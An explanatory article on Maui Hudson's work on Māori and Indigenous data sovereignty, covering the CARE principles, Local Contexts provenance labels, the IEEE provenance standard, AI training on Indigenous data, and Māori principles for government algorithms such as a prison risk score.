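# Maui Hudson on Māori Data Sovereignty and Indigenous Protocols for AI

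## Who Maui Hudson is and what Indigenous data sovereignty means

Maui Hudson is a professor at the University of Waikato in Aotearoa New Zealand who works on research ethics and the control of data about Indigenous peoples. Over the past decade he has helped build a movement for Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that an Indigenous people's own laws and protocols should govern data from or about them, wherever it is held. More recently, Hudson has built on this claim to argue that AI systems that use Indigenous data, or are applied to Indigenous people, should be subject to Indigenous authority.

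### From physiotherapy to data

Hudson came to data through health. In a biographical note for The Conversation, he describes training as a physiotherapist, learning te reo Māori (the Māori language), working alongside traditional Māori healers, and then doing postgraduate study in research ethics. The *Māui Hudson* entry in Kōmako, a bibliography of Māori writers, lists what followed: a 2009 article on research ethics and the Treaty of Waitangi, a 2010 article on collective consent, and *Te Ara Tika*, a set of guidelines for Māori research ethics that he wrote with four colleagues, also in 2010. So well before anyone in New Zealand spoke of data sovereignty, he was already working on how a group, as opposed to a single patient or volunteer, agrees to research.

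Maui Hudson directs the University of Waikato's Te Kotahi Research Institute. The university's *Maui Hudson* page lists his iwi (tribal) affiliations as Whakatōhea, Ngāruahine and Te Māhurehure, and his subjects as Indigenous ethics, data sovereignty and the relationship between science and mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge). He is a council member of Local Contexts, which makes digital labels that link Indigenous material to its source.

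Hudson is a founding member of two networks. The first grew out of a workshop in Canberra in July 2015, where Māori researchers and others discussed what the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples implied for data. That October, attendees at a meeting in Hopuhopu agreed to form Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, and those at a second meeting approved its charter in April 2016. Hudson sat on the working group, where his areas were indigenous knowledge and genetic data. The charter includes a request that researchers who use Māori data follow Māori ethics frameworks, and *Te Ara Tika* is the only one it lists.

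The second network, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA), dates from a workshop in Oñati, in the Basque Country, in July 2019. Participants from seven countries concluded that privacy law, which protects individuals, does too little to protect peoples, and they called for collective privacy laws and standards. For example, a person can consent to give a DNA sample, but the sample also describes that person's ancestors, living relatives and descendants, as the data ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru said in RNZ's *Privacy protection and data challenges* (2024). He said health records, by contrast, should belong to the individual, and that people still need to discuss where to draw the line between individual and collective data.

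### Whose law governs the data

The phrase "data sovereignty" comes from cloud computing, where it means that data is subject to the law of the country it is stored in. If a firm in Auckland rents space on a server in Sydney, the files it puts there come within reach of Australian law. In *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, an interview with the organisation IT for Change, Hudson presents the Indigenous version as a reversal of this, in which data should come under the laws of the nation "from which it is collected", wherever it is stored.

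Hudson (2018), in *Māori Data Sovereignty*, a set of lecture slides, specifies in a parenthesis that the nations in question include tribal nations. The principle can therefore apply to Māori control of Māori data or to one tribe's control of its own. Without that clarification, an official might reply that New Zealand law already governs data about Māori because the data comes from New Zealand. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026), in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, also extend "laws" to include a people's protocols and governance structures. For Māori, that includes tikanga, the customary rules of right conduct, which an overseas data centre has no general duty to follow.

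The cloud-computing rule more or less describes what courts and police can already do, whereas the Indigenous version is a claim about what ought to happen. Someone has to write that claim into a contract, policy or statute before it obliges anyone else.

Māori data sovereignty is a claim over a wide range of data. Te Mana Raraunga's *Māori Data Sovereignty Network Charter* defines Māori data as data that Māori produce, data about Māori, and data about the environments with which Māori have relationships. Under this definition, Māori data includes a tribal enrolment list, but also a scientist's measurements of a river, even if no Māori person took part in collecting them.

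The records of Te Tumu Paeroa, the office of the Māori Trustee, are one example. The trustee administers about 1,800 Māori land trusts and similar bodies for more than 100,000 owners. In August 2024 the public broadcaster RNZ reported that the office was moving its data from offshore centres to one in New Zealand after years of negotiation with Microsoft, and that the owners of the data would hold the encryption keys. How much of the data had been abroad is uncertain, since Microsoft's *Cloud agreement enables more sustainable innovation with Māori land* describes much of it as having been in on-premises data centres. Any data held overseas was subject to the host country's law, regardless of what the landowners or their tikanga required.

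Storing data in New Zealand may help, but it does not give Māori the authority over their data that Hudson's definition requires. Gehan Gunasekara, who teaches commercial law at the University of Auckland, reminded RNZ that the authorities had locked down internet entrepreneur Kim Dotcom's New Zealand servers at the FBI's request, which cut innocent customers off from their own photographs. Tahu Kukutai, a founding member of both networks, told Te Ao Māori News that the US CLOUD Act puts Māori data at risk even on servers inside New Zealand, if an American company runs them.

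### The Treaty argument

Many Indigenous peoples could make the case so far, but Māori have a further argument based on the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori and the Crown (now the New Zealand state) signed in 1840. One clause of the English text guaranteed Māori "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands, forests, fisheries and other properties. The Māori text uses the word taonga, meaning something treasured, where the English has "other properties". If data is a taonga, the guarantee covers it, and the Crown has obligations to Māori regarding the data it holds.

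The Māori text also goes further than the English by promising *te tino rangatiratanga* rather than possession. Hudson reproduces the Māori clause in the 2018 slides and explains the phrase as "chiefly authority over lands, villages and all things precious". Authority is a right to govern, which suits data better than a property right like possession, because several parties can hold copies of a dataset at once and the question is usually who decides how the data is used. In the interview Hudson calls individual ownership, of land or of data, "anathema to indigenous sensibilities".

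Hudson's slides report several conflicting answers to the question of whether data is a taonga. In 2016 the law firm Kahui Legal advised that the Waitangi Tribunal, which inquires into alleged breaches of the Treaty, had not yet specifically considered the question. Working from the Tribunal's existing reports, the firm thought that a taonga must be something Māori value and treasure, and that whether data qualifies would depend on context. It suggested a spectrum, with the Crown's obligations varying by dataset. Interviews with Māori informants in 2017 produced three tests that would help place a dataset on such a spectrum: whether it comes from a significant source, whether it can support Māori aspirations for their people or land, and whether it has multiple uses. At a gathering in 2018, members of Te Mana Raraunga went further, saying that all data is taonga because it has inherent value,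 separate from the value it gains when someone uses it.

On the sliding scale, a tribe's genealogies would presumably be treated very differently from a log of parking fines, and a government department could argue that most of what it holds sits near the bottom. If all data are taonga, the department can't make that argument, but the claim is so broad that it gives little help in deciding which datasets need attention first. On the slide itself, Hudson raises the prior question of who the right people are to decide what a taonga is, and he recommends that any assessment be done jointly with iwi and other Māori Treaty partners.

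In the interview, Hudson says that Māori and the Crown have recently begun to discuss data as a taonga and their relative rights in it, but that there are "definitely different expectations and ideas about where they sit". He says offshore data storage is one of the subjects under discussion. On that evidence, the Treaty argument is best understood as a negotiating position with a serious basis in the Treaty's text, and Hudson does not present it as settled law.

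### CARE, and what it adds to FAIR

Hudson also helped write the CARE Principles for a wider audience, including other Indigenous peoples, such as the Sámi and the Cherokee, and database managers abroad, for whom a treaty between Māori and the Crown is of no direct use. CARE stands for Collective benefit, Authority to control, Responsibility and Ethics. He and Stephanie Russo Carroll of the University of Arizona led the workshop that drafted the principles in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers compared existing sets of principles from Indigenous bodies and the open-data world, and sorted them by whether they concerned the data, the people behind it or the purpose of using it. Participants judged that the mainstream sets dealt adequately with the data, so they focused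 on people and purpose.

Collective benefit means that data systems should let Indigenous nations use the data themselves, base policy on it, judge the services they receive, and create data that reflects their own values. Authority to control means that Indigenous peoples set the rules for their data and take an active part in decisions about it, even when a university or ministry holds the files. Responsibility means that whoever works with the data should build respectful relationships with the people it came from and invest in those people's capacity to handle data in their own language and culture. Ethics mostly concerns who assesses the harms, benefits and possible future uses of the data. Indigenous peoples must do this themselves, by their own values, for as long as the data exists. Carroll and colleagues hold that governance has to address all four principles.

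The CARE principles are most directly a response to FAIR, a mainstream 2016 standard for scientific data. FAIR data is Findable, Accessible, Interoperable and Reusable, meaning that other researchers can locate it, learn how to access it, combine it with other data and use it again. All four are properties of the dataset, whereas CARE concerns the people the data comes from. A collection of blood samples could fully meet the FAIR standard even if the people who gave the blood had never heard of the new study using it and stood to gain nothing from it.

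CARE is presented as complementary to FAIR, and for the most part this holds up. FAIR does not require that data be open to everyone. *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (Carroll, Herczog and colleagues, 2021), which Hudson co-wrote, points out that a closed dataset can also be FAIR if it is well described and technically usable. Good documentation even makes CARE easier to apply, because nobody can consult a people about data whose origin was not recorded. Tribal databases, by contrast, tend to follow CARE but fall short on FAIR because they don't describe their contents in enough detail.

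The real conflict is between CARE and open data. The same paper says that data should be as open as Indigenous communities determine, while the Open Data Charter, a set of principles for governments, says that data should be "open by default". Anyone who thinks publicly funded data belongs to the public will lose something under CARE, even if the frameworks are called complementary. The 2020 paper offers a compromise in which Indigenous peoples help decide what "by default" means and can restrict access where they see harm.

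CARE is also only a set of high-level principles, and its authors said in 2020 that the mechanisms for carrying it out still needed research. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes CARE as a minimum standard for all Indigenous data, including old collections, and tells users to put local Indigenous rules first wherever they exist. A researcher with Māori data should therefore start from Māori principles and protocols.

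### Two things to ask for

Hudson's 2018 slides define Māori data sovereignty in two parts. The first, "data for governance", is about access to the data Māori need to run their own affairs and improve their people's lives. The second, "governance of data", is about control, meaning that Māori should have a say over what data others collect and how they use it, so that the data is relevant and responsive to Māori.

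Māori can get useful data without getting power over it, or the reverse. A ministry might send an iwi a copy of its members' education figures and then share the same figures with anyone it likes. Or it might seat Māori on an oversight board for a database that never recorded iwi affiliation. The board would then have power over data that no iwi can use for planning. To prevent the second problem, a checklist in Hudson's slides covers whether a data-sharing agreement provides for collecting ethnicity and iwi affiliation. The demand for access also shows that Hudson does not object to all data collection or use. Te Mana Raraunga complained in its charter that Māori had access to only a small proportion of the data that the state and others collect about them.

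The movement first focused on large databases and the institutions that hold them. Sapignoli and Hudson write that AI had become an urgent concern by April 2025, when about 300 people attended a conference in Canberra, and that it was the specific subject of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's 2026 meeting in Mexico City.

Hudson wrote only some of this movement's texts. The slides and the interview are in his own words. He co-wrote the two CARE papers and, with Maria Sapignoli, the 2026 article. The 2020 paper has fourteen authors, with Carroll as primary author and Hudson as senior author. The charter and the 2025 statement on CARE state the positions of networks he helped to found, but he is not one of the 2025 statement's fifteen named authors. Much of the detailed work on algorithms comes from colleagues in Tikanga in Technology, a Waikato research programme that Hudson led from 2020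 to 2025, and some of its main texts do not list him as an author.

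## Why Hudson opposes unconsented use of Indigenous data, and how provenance labels would help

Hudson made a largely economic argument against unconsented use of Indigenous data in the 2020 interview with IT for Change, two years before ChatGPT appeared. He thinks that open data, intellectual property law and individual consent, though each can sound fair, together give large technology companies control of a community's data without the community's agreement.

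### The extraction argument

Open data may be copied and reused by anyone, which its supporters consider the best way to get value from it. Hudson objects that most of the value goes to whoever has the greatest technical capacity. An iwi and a cloud company can download the same archive of recordings, but only the company is likely to have the engineers and computers to turn them into a product. Hudson compares this to colonial powers extracting physical resources from Indigenous lands.

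The comparison is imperfect, because a company that copies a recording leaves the original in place. But the community loses bargaining power, since nobody needs to negotiate for something that is already free. Hudson also describes a harm that does not depend on sales. Data about communities affects what researchers write and where governments spend money, and he says that those who collect it often blame communities for their own circumstances or overlook them within larger groups.

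Intellectual property law does little to restore the lost bargaining power. It gives an identifiable owner rights for a limited time, after which anyone can use the work. Many traditional songs and medicinal techniques never qualify for protection, so a community must either keep them secret or share them among its members and risk exposing them to everyone. Yet a company that develops a product from the same knowledge can protect the product. Hudson says genetic data about native plants and animals has the same problem.

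In March 1890 an amateur anthropologist, Jesse Walter Fewkes, recorded songs and stories of the Passamaquoddy, a people of northeast Maine, on wax cylinders now held at the Library of Congress in Washington. Anderson, Hudson and colleagues recount in *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (2026) that the rights belonged first to Fewkes and then to Harvard University, and never to the tribe. The copyright has since expired, so in theory anyone can use the songs without permission.

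The rest of the argument concerns individual consent, which has the same weakness for songs as for DNA samples. A woman who uploads a video of her grandmother singing accepts the website's terms, but the song may belong to hundreds of relatives whom nobody asked. Hudson argues that once a company has enough of these uploads, it hardly matters whether it claims to own them, because it holds them and decides who gets access. He goes too far in saying that individual consent plus open data "inevitably" gives Big Tech control, since a law limiting reuse could prevent it, but he fairly describes what happens without such a law.

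*Indigenous Peoples' Rights in Data* (Hudson, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) proposes collective consent instead. Hudson wrote the first draft of the paper, which has sixteen authors. It lists twelve rights, including the relevant community's right to consent to all or part of a project, to refuse, and to withdraw permission later. Communities would also have rights to know who has used their data, to have its origin recorded, to share in the benefits, and in some cases to have it erased. Hudson and his co-authors acknowledge that such principles are not legally enforceable, but hope that spelling out specific rights will give tribes and governments something to write into law.

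Collective consent raises the question of who can give it. The paper notes that tribal communities contain many voices, but leaves each community to reconcile them. A company that wants to use a song known to several tribes would still have to find out whose permission it needs.

### Aggregation without centralization

Hudson accepts that combining data creates value, but he objects to one company controlling all of it. He proposes instead "aggregation without centralization", a federation in which communities keep authority over their own data and negotiate how to share the value of combining it, with decisions made at several levels.

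For example, ten iwi could each keep their own language recordings and let a shared speech recognition model learn from all of them, on terms each iwi set. The model would probably work better than one trained on a single iwi's recordings. Hudson does not specify a technical design. Someone would have to hold the finished model, so the iwi would need an agreement about that too.

Hudson doubts that governments will rewrite the global rules on trade and intellectual property, because rich countries benefit from them and changes require broad agreement. He suggests that transparency in digital infrastructure "may be the path of least resistance". People first need to know which data is Indigenous and where it is. Provenance labels are meant to provide this information, and they can start working before any law changes.

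### From open data to AI training

The 2020 interview mentions AI only in passing, but in their 2026 article, Sapignoli and Hudson list the extraction of Indigenous data for AI training among the risks that speakers raised at a UN event in 2025. They argue for Indigenous authority over "the linguistic and cultural resources from which digital technologies learn", including how others extract, process and circulate them.

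The older argument applies quite directly to AI. Developers who scrape the web, or copy it automatically, treat whatever they can reach as open, and few organisations can afford to train the largest models on the data collected. A developer can charge for a model even if no law protects the songs and stories in its training data. The people who posted those songs consented individually, if at all. Training also makes use harder to detect, since an outsider can't simply open a finished model and see which recordings went into it.

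The Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA) held a meeting on AI in Texcoco, near Mexico City, on 25–27 February 2026. The 2025 Canberra conference had identified a need for Indigenous protocols for AI, and GIDA then planned seven sessions for members of Indigenous data networks and for scholars and activists from Latin America and Africa. According to Sapignoli and Hudson, participants said AI worsens harms the movement had already described, and they called for more Indigenous participation and more Indigenous-led uses of AI.

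Hudson made a similar demand in AI Australia's 2023 podcast *Maori Data Sovereignty*, with Megan Tapsell and Karaitiana Taiuru. According to its summary, the guests called on corporations to involve Indigenous people and pay them fairly when working with data that affects their communities. Companies could still use Indigenous data under these terms if communities agreed.

In the interview and the 2026 article, Hudson criticises large technology companies but does not accuse any named AI firm or te reo Māori model. The article mentions ChatGPT because a performing arts group used it to help write a haka. Others have made more specific complaints, especially about Whisper, a speech recognition system that OpenAI released in September 2022. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that OpenAI had trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio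 from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori.

Papa Reo, a Māori language technology project, asked where the developers of systems like Whisper got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to create something from it and release the result as open source (quoted in Willison, 2023, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*). Hudson's economic argument only partly covers this complaint. Papa Reo objected even though OpenAI let anyone use Whisper for free, because its concern was who had the authority to give Whisper away.

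Te Taka Keegan, a Waikato computer scientist who worked on Hudson's Tikanga in Technology programme, had a similar worry about ChatGPT. In RNZ's *How will ChatGPT impact te reo Māori?* (2023), he found its Māori alarmingly good and guessed that OpenAI had scraped the data from social media. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) reported on a workshop where the technologist Amber Craig compared today's AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, which European powers used to claim Indigenous lands.

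### What a label records and how it travels

Hudson sits on the council of Local Contexts, a nonprofit that offers communities two kinds of digital labels. Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels are for cultural material such as songs, photographs and stories. Biocultural (BC) Labels are for biological samples and data derived from them, such as genetic sequences.

There are 30 Labels. Some record provenance, such as which people a song comes from. Others set out a community's protocols for sharing material, or the uses the community permits. Communities use the TK Non-Commercial Label, for instance, to ask users not to make money from the material. Each Label has a fixed icon and title, but a community can rewrite the text to fit its own rules.

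Only communities apply Labels, which prevents an archive from deciding on a tribe's behalf what the tribe permits. Museums, archives and researchers can instead apply Local Contexts Notices, which disclose that Indigenous people may have rights in the material and can serve as placeholders until the community adds its own Labels.

Labels are part of an item's metadata, the information a database stores about it. The Local Contexts Hub, a web portal, gives each labelled project a permanent identifier. Anderson and colleagues recommend that archives put this identifier in the "rights" field of the item's record, where a copyright licence can also go. Another database that copies the full record can then copy the Label too.

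Starting in 2015, the Library of Congress worked with the Passamaquoddy tribe and Local Contexts to label recordings from 31 cylinders. Elders listened to the songs and identified their content, and the library added the tribe's Labels and knowledge to its catalogue. The elders and language speakers agreed to share more than 70% of the recordings for public education, provided that the records named the Passamaquoddy and nobody used the songs commercially.

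This took several years of relationship-building for one small collection. The whole system is also still small. Local Contexts' *Grounding Indigenous Rights* counts 51 communities, 58 institutions and 194 researchers among the Hub's users. A developer who avoided every labelled item on the web would still take in a lot of unlabelled Indigenous material.

### The IEEE standard

A technical standard could help databases record provenance in compatible ways, whether or not they use Local Contexts. IEEE (2025), an international professional body for engineers, published IEEE 2890-2025, *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data*, in November 2025. It describes what provenance information should include, when and where to disclose it, and how to embed it digitally so that it can move between databases. It covers historical collections as well as new data. As a recommended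 practice, it gives guidance but does not itself oblige organisations to follow it.

The standard's term "data actors" covers devices, applications, systems and organisations as well as people, according to the Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process...* (2025). A program that copies recordings from the web would therefore count as a data actor, and so would an AI model that learns from them. But the standard makes the humans in charge of these systems responsible for what the systems do with data, including recording its provenance. A company could not excuse a missing record by saying that its software had collected the data automatically.

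Hudson supported the standard but does not appear to have led it. Stephanie Russo Carroll chaired the working group, and Jane Anderson of New York University was vice chair. The Native Nations Institute's *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard* (2026) does not list Hudson among the officers, but it lists him as one of five speakers in a February 2026 webinar about the standard's development. GIDA, the alliance he co-founded, also supported the work, and its *IEEE Provenance* mentions two consultation webinars in 2023.

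### One song, from archive to training set

An invented example shows where this system might fail. A New Zealand archive has a 1950s recording of a waiata, a Māori song, whose copyright has expired. An iwi recognises the singer and applies two Labels, one naming the iwi as the source and one asking for no commercial use. The archive adds the identifier to its online catalogue, where visitors can see both Labels.

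A larger database then copies the archive's records. If it has no field for the identifier, the song arrives without its Labels. Something similar has happened to records from Manaaki Whenua Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute. It has applied Biocultural Notices and Labels to almost 700,000 specimen records and shares records with an international biodiversity database. *Recognizing Indigenous Interests*, a policy brief by Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, says that a work plan to make the Notices and Labels visible there too was still under way.

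Next, someone downloads the sound file and posts it on a video site under a new title. The Labels were in the archive's catalogue, so the new copy has none. When an AI company later scrapes the web for audio, it finds both copies. Its filter screens out music under copyright, and the waiata passes. If the company had also set the filter to look for Local Contexts identifiers, it would have caught the archive's copy but missed the one on the video site.

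Even if a Label survives all this, the company can ignore it. Engineers mix the waiata with millions of other files and use them to adjust the numbers that make up the model. Unless they keep a separate record of sources, the Labels are lost in this process. The model might later produce a similar melody with no indication that it came from the iwi.

Under the IEEE standard, the people running the database, the scraper and the training process should each have preserved the song's provenance. Enforcing the non-commercial request would take more than provenance, since even a perfect record of where the song came from does not stop anyone from selling a model trained on it.

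### Objections and replies

Open data has public value, though Hudson says little about it in his interview. Ngapera Riley, whose company Figure.NZ works to make New Zealand data widely available, told RNZ that the company had decided letting people use information was better than hiding it. Riley also hoped that tools like ChatGPT could help preserve te reo Māori, if Māori were actively involved. If developers left the language out of their models, its speakers might have to use English or put up with worse tools. Open data can also help meet the movement's own demand for access to data about Māori.

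Hudson's collaborators reply that asking a community for permission need not mean closing its data. Creative Commons reported that Jane Anderson quoted the movement's phrase "as open as possible and as closed as necessary" at the September 2026 launch of the guidance by Creative Commons and Local Contexts. The Passamaquoddy case supports this, since the tribe chose to share most of the recordings. The right approach is much less clear for millions of files whose communities of origin have not yet been asked. If those files are open by default, developers can use them before a community can object, but closing them by default could block uses that the community would have welcomed.

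The weak legal force of Labels is a more serious problem. In the 2024 policy brief, Anderson and colleagues say that Labels create ethical obligations but no legal ones, and that a researcher or company using open genetic data can decide whether to engage with the community. They also leave it to the researcher to decide what to do when a dataset combines material with many different Labels. A company that already intends to behave well can learn a lot from a Label, but Labels don't require other companies to change what they do.

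Creative Commons licences, which copyright holders use to let others share their work, do not fill this gap. Creative Commons' *Sharing Indigenous Cultural Heritage Online* (2020) explains that the licences operate only within copyright, so they don't fully address conditions based on Indigenous rights. A licence can also conflict with a community's Label. For example, a museum might release a photograph under a licence that allows any use with credit, while the Label reads "Community Use Only".

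The 2026 guidance, which Hudson co-wrote, recommends displaying both the licence and the Label. Anderson and colleagues say there is "no incompatibility" between them, because the licence expresses rights under copyright and the Label cultural rights, and that dialogue can resolve any conflict. This is reasonable advice for a museum, which can talk to the community before it chooses a licence, but it helps less once the photograph is online, because an AI developer can rely on the licence without ever talking to the community.

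Labels may still lead to stronger arrangements. At the launch, Hudson called acknowledging Indigenous peoples "in some ways, the least you can do". He placed attribution through Labels a step above that, and shared authority over decisions at the top. His own iwi, Whakatōhea, applied Labels to a feather cloak at the Fowler Museum in Los Angeles in 2024, and Creative Commons reported that the relationship was leading to an exhibition of Whakatōhea weaving in October 2026. Communities can also use data access agreements, but these bind only those who sign them, not an AI company that scrapes a public website. Unlike the museum, such a company may not want a relationship with the community.

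Models that companies have already trained are an even harder problem. A Label added today cannot change what OpenAI used for Whisper in 2022, and deleting a recording from a dataset does not remove its influence from a model trained on it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the recording, but that is expensive, and nobody can recall every copy of a model that people have freely downloaded. Hudson and colleagues include erasure and the withdrawal of consent among their twelve rights, but concede that finding ways to put each right into practice may take time. For now, Labels are more useful for the next training run, if the developer checks for them first.

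## What rules Hudson and colleagues want for algorithms

Hudson and his colleagues want rules for algorithms as well as provenance labels for data, because labels can show a developer where data came from but don't help a prisoner whose parole depends partly on a computer-generated risk score. They particularly want rules for the algorithms that government agencies use in decisions about Māori.

### The 2020 report on automated decisions

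West, Wilson and colleagues (2020) examined the problem in *Māori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision-Making* for the Digital Council, which advised the government on technology. Hudson was one of the four authors. They reviewed existing research, then held a one-day wānanga, a Māori gathering for shared learning and deliberation, on 21 October 2020. They name 17 participants, most of them Māori with expertise in technology.

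A central finding is that data, algorithms and the systems around them can't be separated. For example, the New Zealand model nzRISK estimates a patient's risk of dying after surgery, and being Māori raises the estimate about as much as being nearly ten years older. The estimate may well be accurate, but Hudson and colleagues imagine a hospital using it to fast-track low-risk patients. Māori already have more trouble getting specialist appointments, and this policy would push many of them further back in the queue even if the code worked perfectly. One participant in the wānanga found it hard to trust automated decisions "when manual decision-making was never trustworthy".

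The report has six recommendations:

1. Build data and digital skills in Māori communities and among Māori practitioners.
2. Develop robust ways to assess whether algorithms are equitable.
3. Give Māori a meaningful part in institutions' assessments of their own algorithms.
4. Support partnership in governing, developing and using algorithms.
5. Create a Māori values framework and tikanga guidelines for automated decisions.
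6. Explore uses that involve te reo Māori, tikanga and mātauranga Māori.

One invited gathering can show what worries well-informed people and which remedies they would consider, but not how many Māori agree with them. The authors' summary doesn't record how many participants held each view. Prisoners or hospital patients might have had different priorities from technologists. The participants also questioned their brief. One argument was that if trust means a willingness to be vulnerable, nobody could reasonably expect Māori to trust the government's use of these systems, so the council was asking the wrong question.

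### Cultural licence

Agencies that want to use data in new ways often talk about "social licence", meaning that the public trusts them enough to accept those uses. West and colleagues think this is a poor basis for decisions about Māori, who have historical reasons to distrust official data. Social licence also relies on the trust of individuals, but a use of data can be safe for each individual and still harm the group.

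Their example is a national police programme that tests wastewater for methamphetamine and other drugs. It complies with privacy law because nobody can trace a result to a person. But the results describe drug use in whole communities, and Hudson and colleagues consider the programme an extension of state surveillance over those communities.

They prefer "cultural licence", which Te Mana Raraunga proposed in 2017. It depends on the collective trust of iwi and Māori as Treaty partners, and Te Mana Raraunga wanted it to give them access to the data and a say in its use. Cultural licence would not necessarily end the wastewater tests, since a community might want the figures to argue for a treatment clinic. It is less clear whose agreement the police would need, because a town's sewers serve all its residents.

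### The Algorithm Charter

In late 2019 the government circulated a draft Algorithm Charter, a set of commitments that agencies could choose to sign. In February 2020, Te Mana Raraunga called the draft "insufficient to protect Māori rights and interests" in its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter*. The submission states the network's position and names no individual authors.

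Much of the draft concerned transparency, but an agency can be completely open about an algorithm that treats people unfairly. Te Mana Raraunga also objected that agencies would set up their own accountability processes, with no independent review or clear remedy when someone found bias. It called for regulation that included accountability, redress and Māori data governance at all levels, and for regular government reports on how algorithms affect Māori. It wanted free, prior and informed consent to be the "preferred approach" to all government collection and use of data. "Preferred" seems to leave room for exceptions, which a government would need to collect taxes or investigate crimes.

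The final charter, released in July 2020, added a reference to the Treaty but left out Māori data sovereignty on the grounds that it was complex and needed separate consideration. West and colleagues reply that agencies build these models from data, so the two subjects can't be separated. As an example of self-assessment going wrong, they cite the Department of Internal Affairs, which rated a facial recognition project as medium risk although its own answers fitted the description of a high-risk one.

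People at the wānanga had mixed views on regulation. They wanted a strong Māori regulatory body, but warned that legislation moves too slowly to be the main safeguard. They suggested adding guidelines and a Māori professional group with a code of ethics. Legislation is not explicitly among the report's six recommendations, and the third works within the self-assessment that Te Mana Raraunga had criticised. Guidelines are faster to write than laws, but a professional code binds only those who join, and one comment at the wānanga was that 99% of algorithms are built overseas.

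### Six principles for algorithms

*Māori algorithmic sovereignty*, by Brown, Wilson and colleagues (2023), offered the values framework that the 2020 report had called for. It appeared in the *Data Science Journal* in 2024. Hudson led Tikanga in Technology, the programme that funded the work, but is not one of the ten authors. They thank him for feedback, along with participants in two Māori AI wānanga, the first in 2022.

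Hudson and colleagues define Māori algorithmic sovereignty as the idea that Māori laws and governance should apply to algorithms that use Māori data, or that are applied to Māori people or to environments in which Māori have rights and interests. They use "algorithm" to mean the whole decision-making process, including the motives behind it, the data, the code and what people do with the results. The definition is broad enough to include a tax office's fraud detector that screens the whole population, even if its designers never thought about Māori.

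The six principles are the ones Te Mana Raraunga had already published for data. Brown and colleagues adapted the sub-principles to algorithms and added two, redress and privacy.

| Principle | Sub-principles |
|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga (authority) | Control: Māori have the right to control an algorithm's development and use. Jurisdiction: inputs and outputs stay in New Zealand whenever possible. Self-determination: Māori take part in ways that strengthen their self-governance. |
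| Whakapapa (relationships) | Transparency: the people, motives and data involved are clear before anyone applies the algorithm. Data relationship: uses of Māori data are clear and follow Māori data sovereignty principles. Sustainability: Māori and the environment benefit in the long term. |
| Whanaungatanga (obligations) | Balancing rights: developers weigh individuals' rights, risks and benefits against those of their groups. Redress: Māori can challenge results that affect them. Accountability: developers answer to the Māori individuals and communities affected. |
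| Kotahitanga (collective benefit) | Benefit: Māori gain individually and collectively, with as little harm as possible. Capacity building: developers include Māori throughout and build skills on both sides. Solidarity: Māori get support to work with other Indigenous peoples and groups facing discrimination. |
| Manaakitanga (reciprocity) | Respect: the algorithm upholds the dignity of Māori. Privacy: developers consider collective as well as individual privacy. Consent: affected Māori communities give free, prior and informed consent to development and use. |
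| Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) | Protection: Māori can exercise guardianship over the data, code and results. Ethics: tikanga and Māori knowledge guide access and use. Restrictions: Māori decide which inputs and outputs are restricted and which are open. |

The list includes a right to control algorithms and a right to participate in developing them. An agency could satisfy the right to participate by giving Māori two seats on a board of ten, but the right to control would presumably require at least a veto. Brown and colleagues don't say which right should take priority when an agency offers only participation.

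### A prison risk score

The Department of Corrections built a risk score called RoC*RoI from the criminal histories of more than 130,000 people. It estimates how likely a person is to be convicted again within five years. West and colleagues describe its use in pre-sentence reports, parole and decisions about which interventions an offender receives.

In the original version, being Māori raised a person's score. Tom Hemopo challenged this as discriminatory before the Waitangi Tribunal on behalf of the iwi Ngāti Kahungunu. In 2004 Corrections removed the effect of ethnicity and reweighted other variables, which kept the score as accurate as before. The Tribunal concluded in 2005 that these changes answered most of Hemopo's original concerns about the score. West and colleagues disagree because they think the other variables now stand in for ethnicity and make the problem harder to detect.

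As an invented example, suppose a score adds 4 points for being Māori and 2 for each past conviction, and Māori in the records average four more convictions than other people. The average gap between the groups is 4 + (2 × 4) = 12 points. If officials remove the 4 points for ethnicity but raise the points per conviction to 3, the average gap is still 3 × 4 = 12 points.

But a Māori and a non-Māori offender with the same number of convictions would now get the same score. Hemopo, however, reported that Māori still scored higher when he entered details that were identical except for ethnicity. West and colleagues call this statistically unsurprising, but stand-in variables can't explain a gap between two people whose other details are the same. Either the version Hemopo tested still used ethnicity, or some other detail differed. West and colleagues' broader criticism still holds, because conviction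 records reflect whom the police charge as well as who commits crimes.

Brown and colleagues do not mention RoC*RoI, so applying their principles to it is speculative. Transparency would probably have required Corrections to explain, before anyone used the score, why it counted ethnicity, and later to explain what replaced ethnicity in 2004. Redress would let a prisoner dispute an individual score before a parole hearing, whereas Hemopo's claim challenged the policy as a whole. Māori would also control what the score is used for. A high score could lead to more help with rehabilitation or a longer stay in prison, and Māori might well accept the first use and reject the second.

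For an algorithm already in use, Hudson and colleagues recommend measuring whether its results are biased, using the principles to investigate why, and comparing the repaired version with the old one. They leave how to measure bias to other papers. The choice of method could determine whether a prison score is found to be biased. If Māori and non-Māori have different reconviction rates, a score can be equally reliable for both groups and still wrongly label a larger share of Māori as high risk.

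Consent is the hardest principle to apply here. Ngāti Kahungunu could refuse the score, but New Zealand's prisons hold members of many iwi. If another iwi agreed to it, Corrections might have to assess two prisoners in the same cell block differently. A prisoner with a low score might also want the parole board to see it, even if their iwi had refused it. Participants at the wānanga discussed a central Māori body, which would need a mandate from iwi and hapū (kin groups within iwi), and a decentralised system in which each group decides for itself. A central body seems more workable for a national prison score, though it would give each iwi less control.

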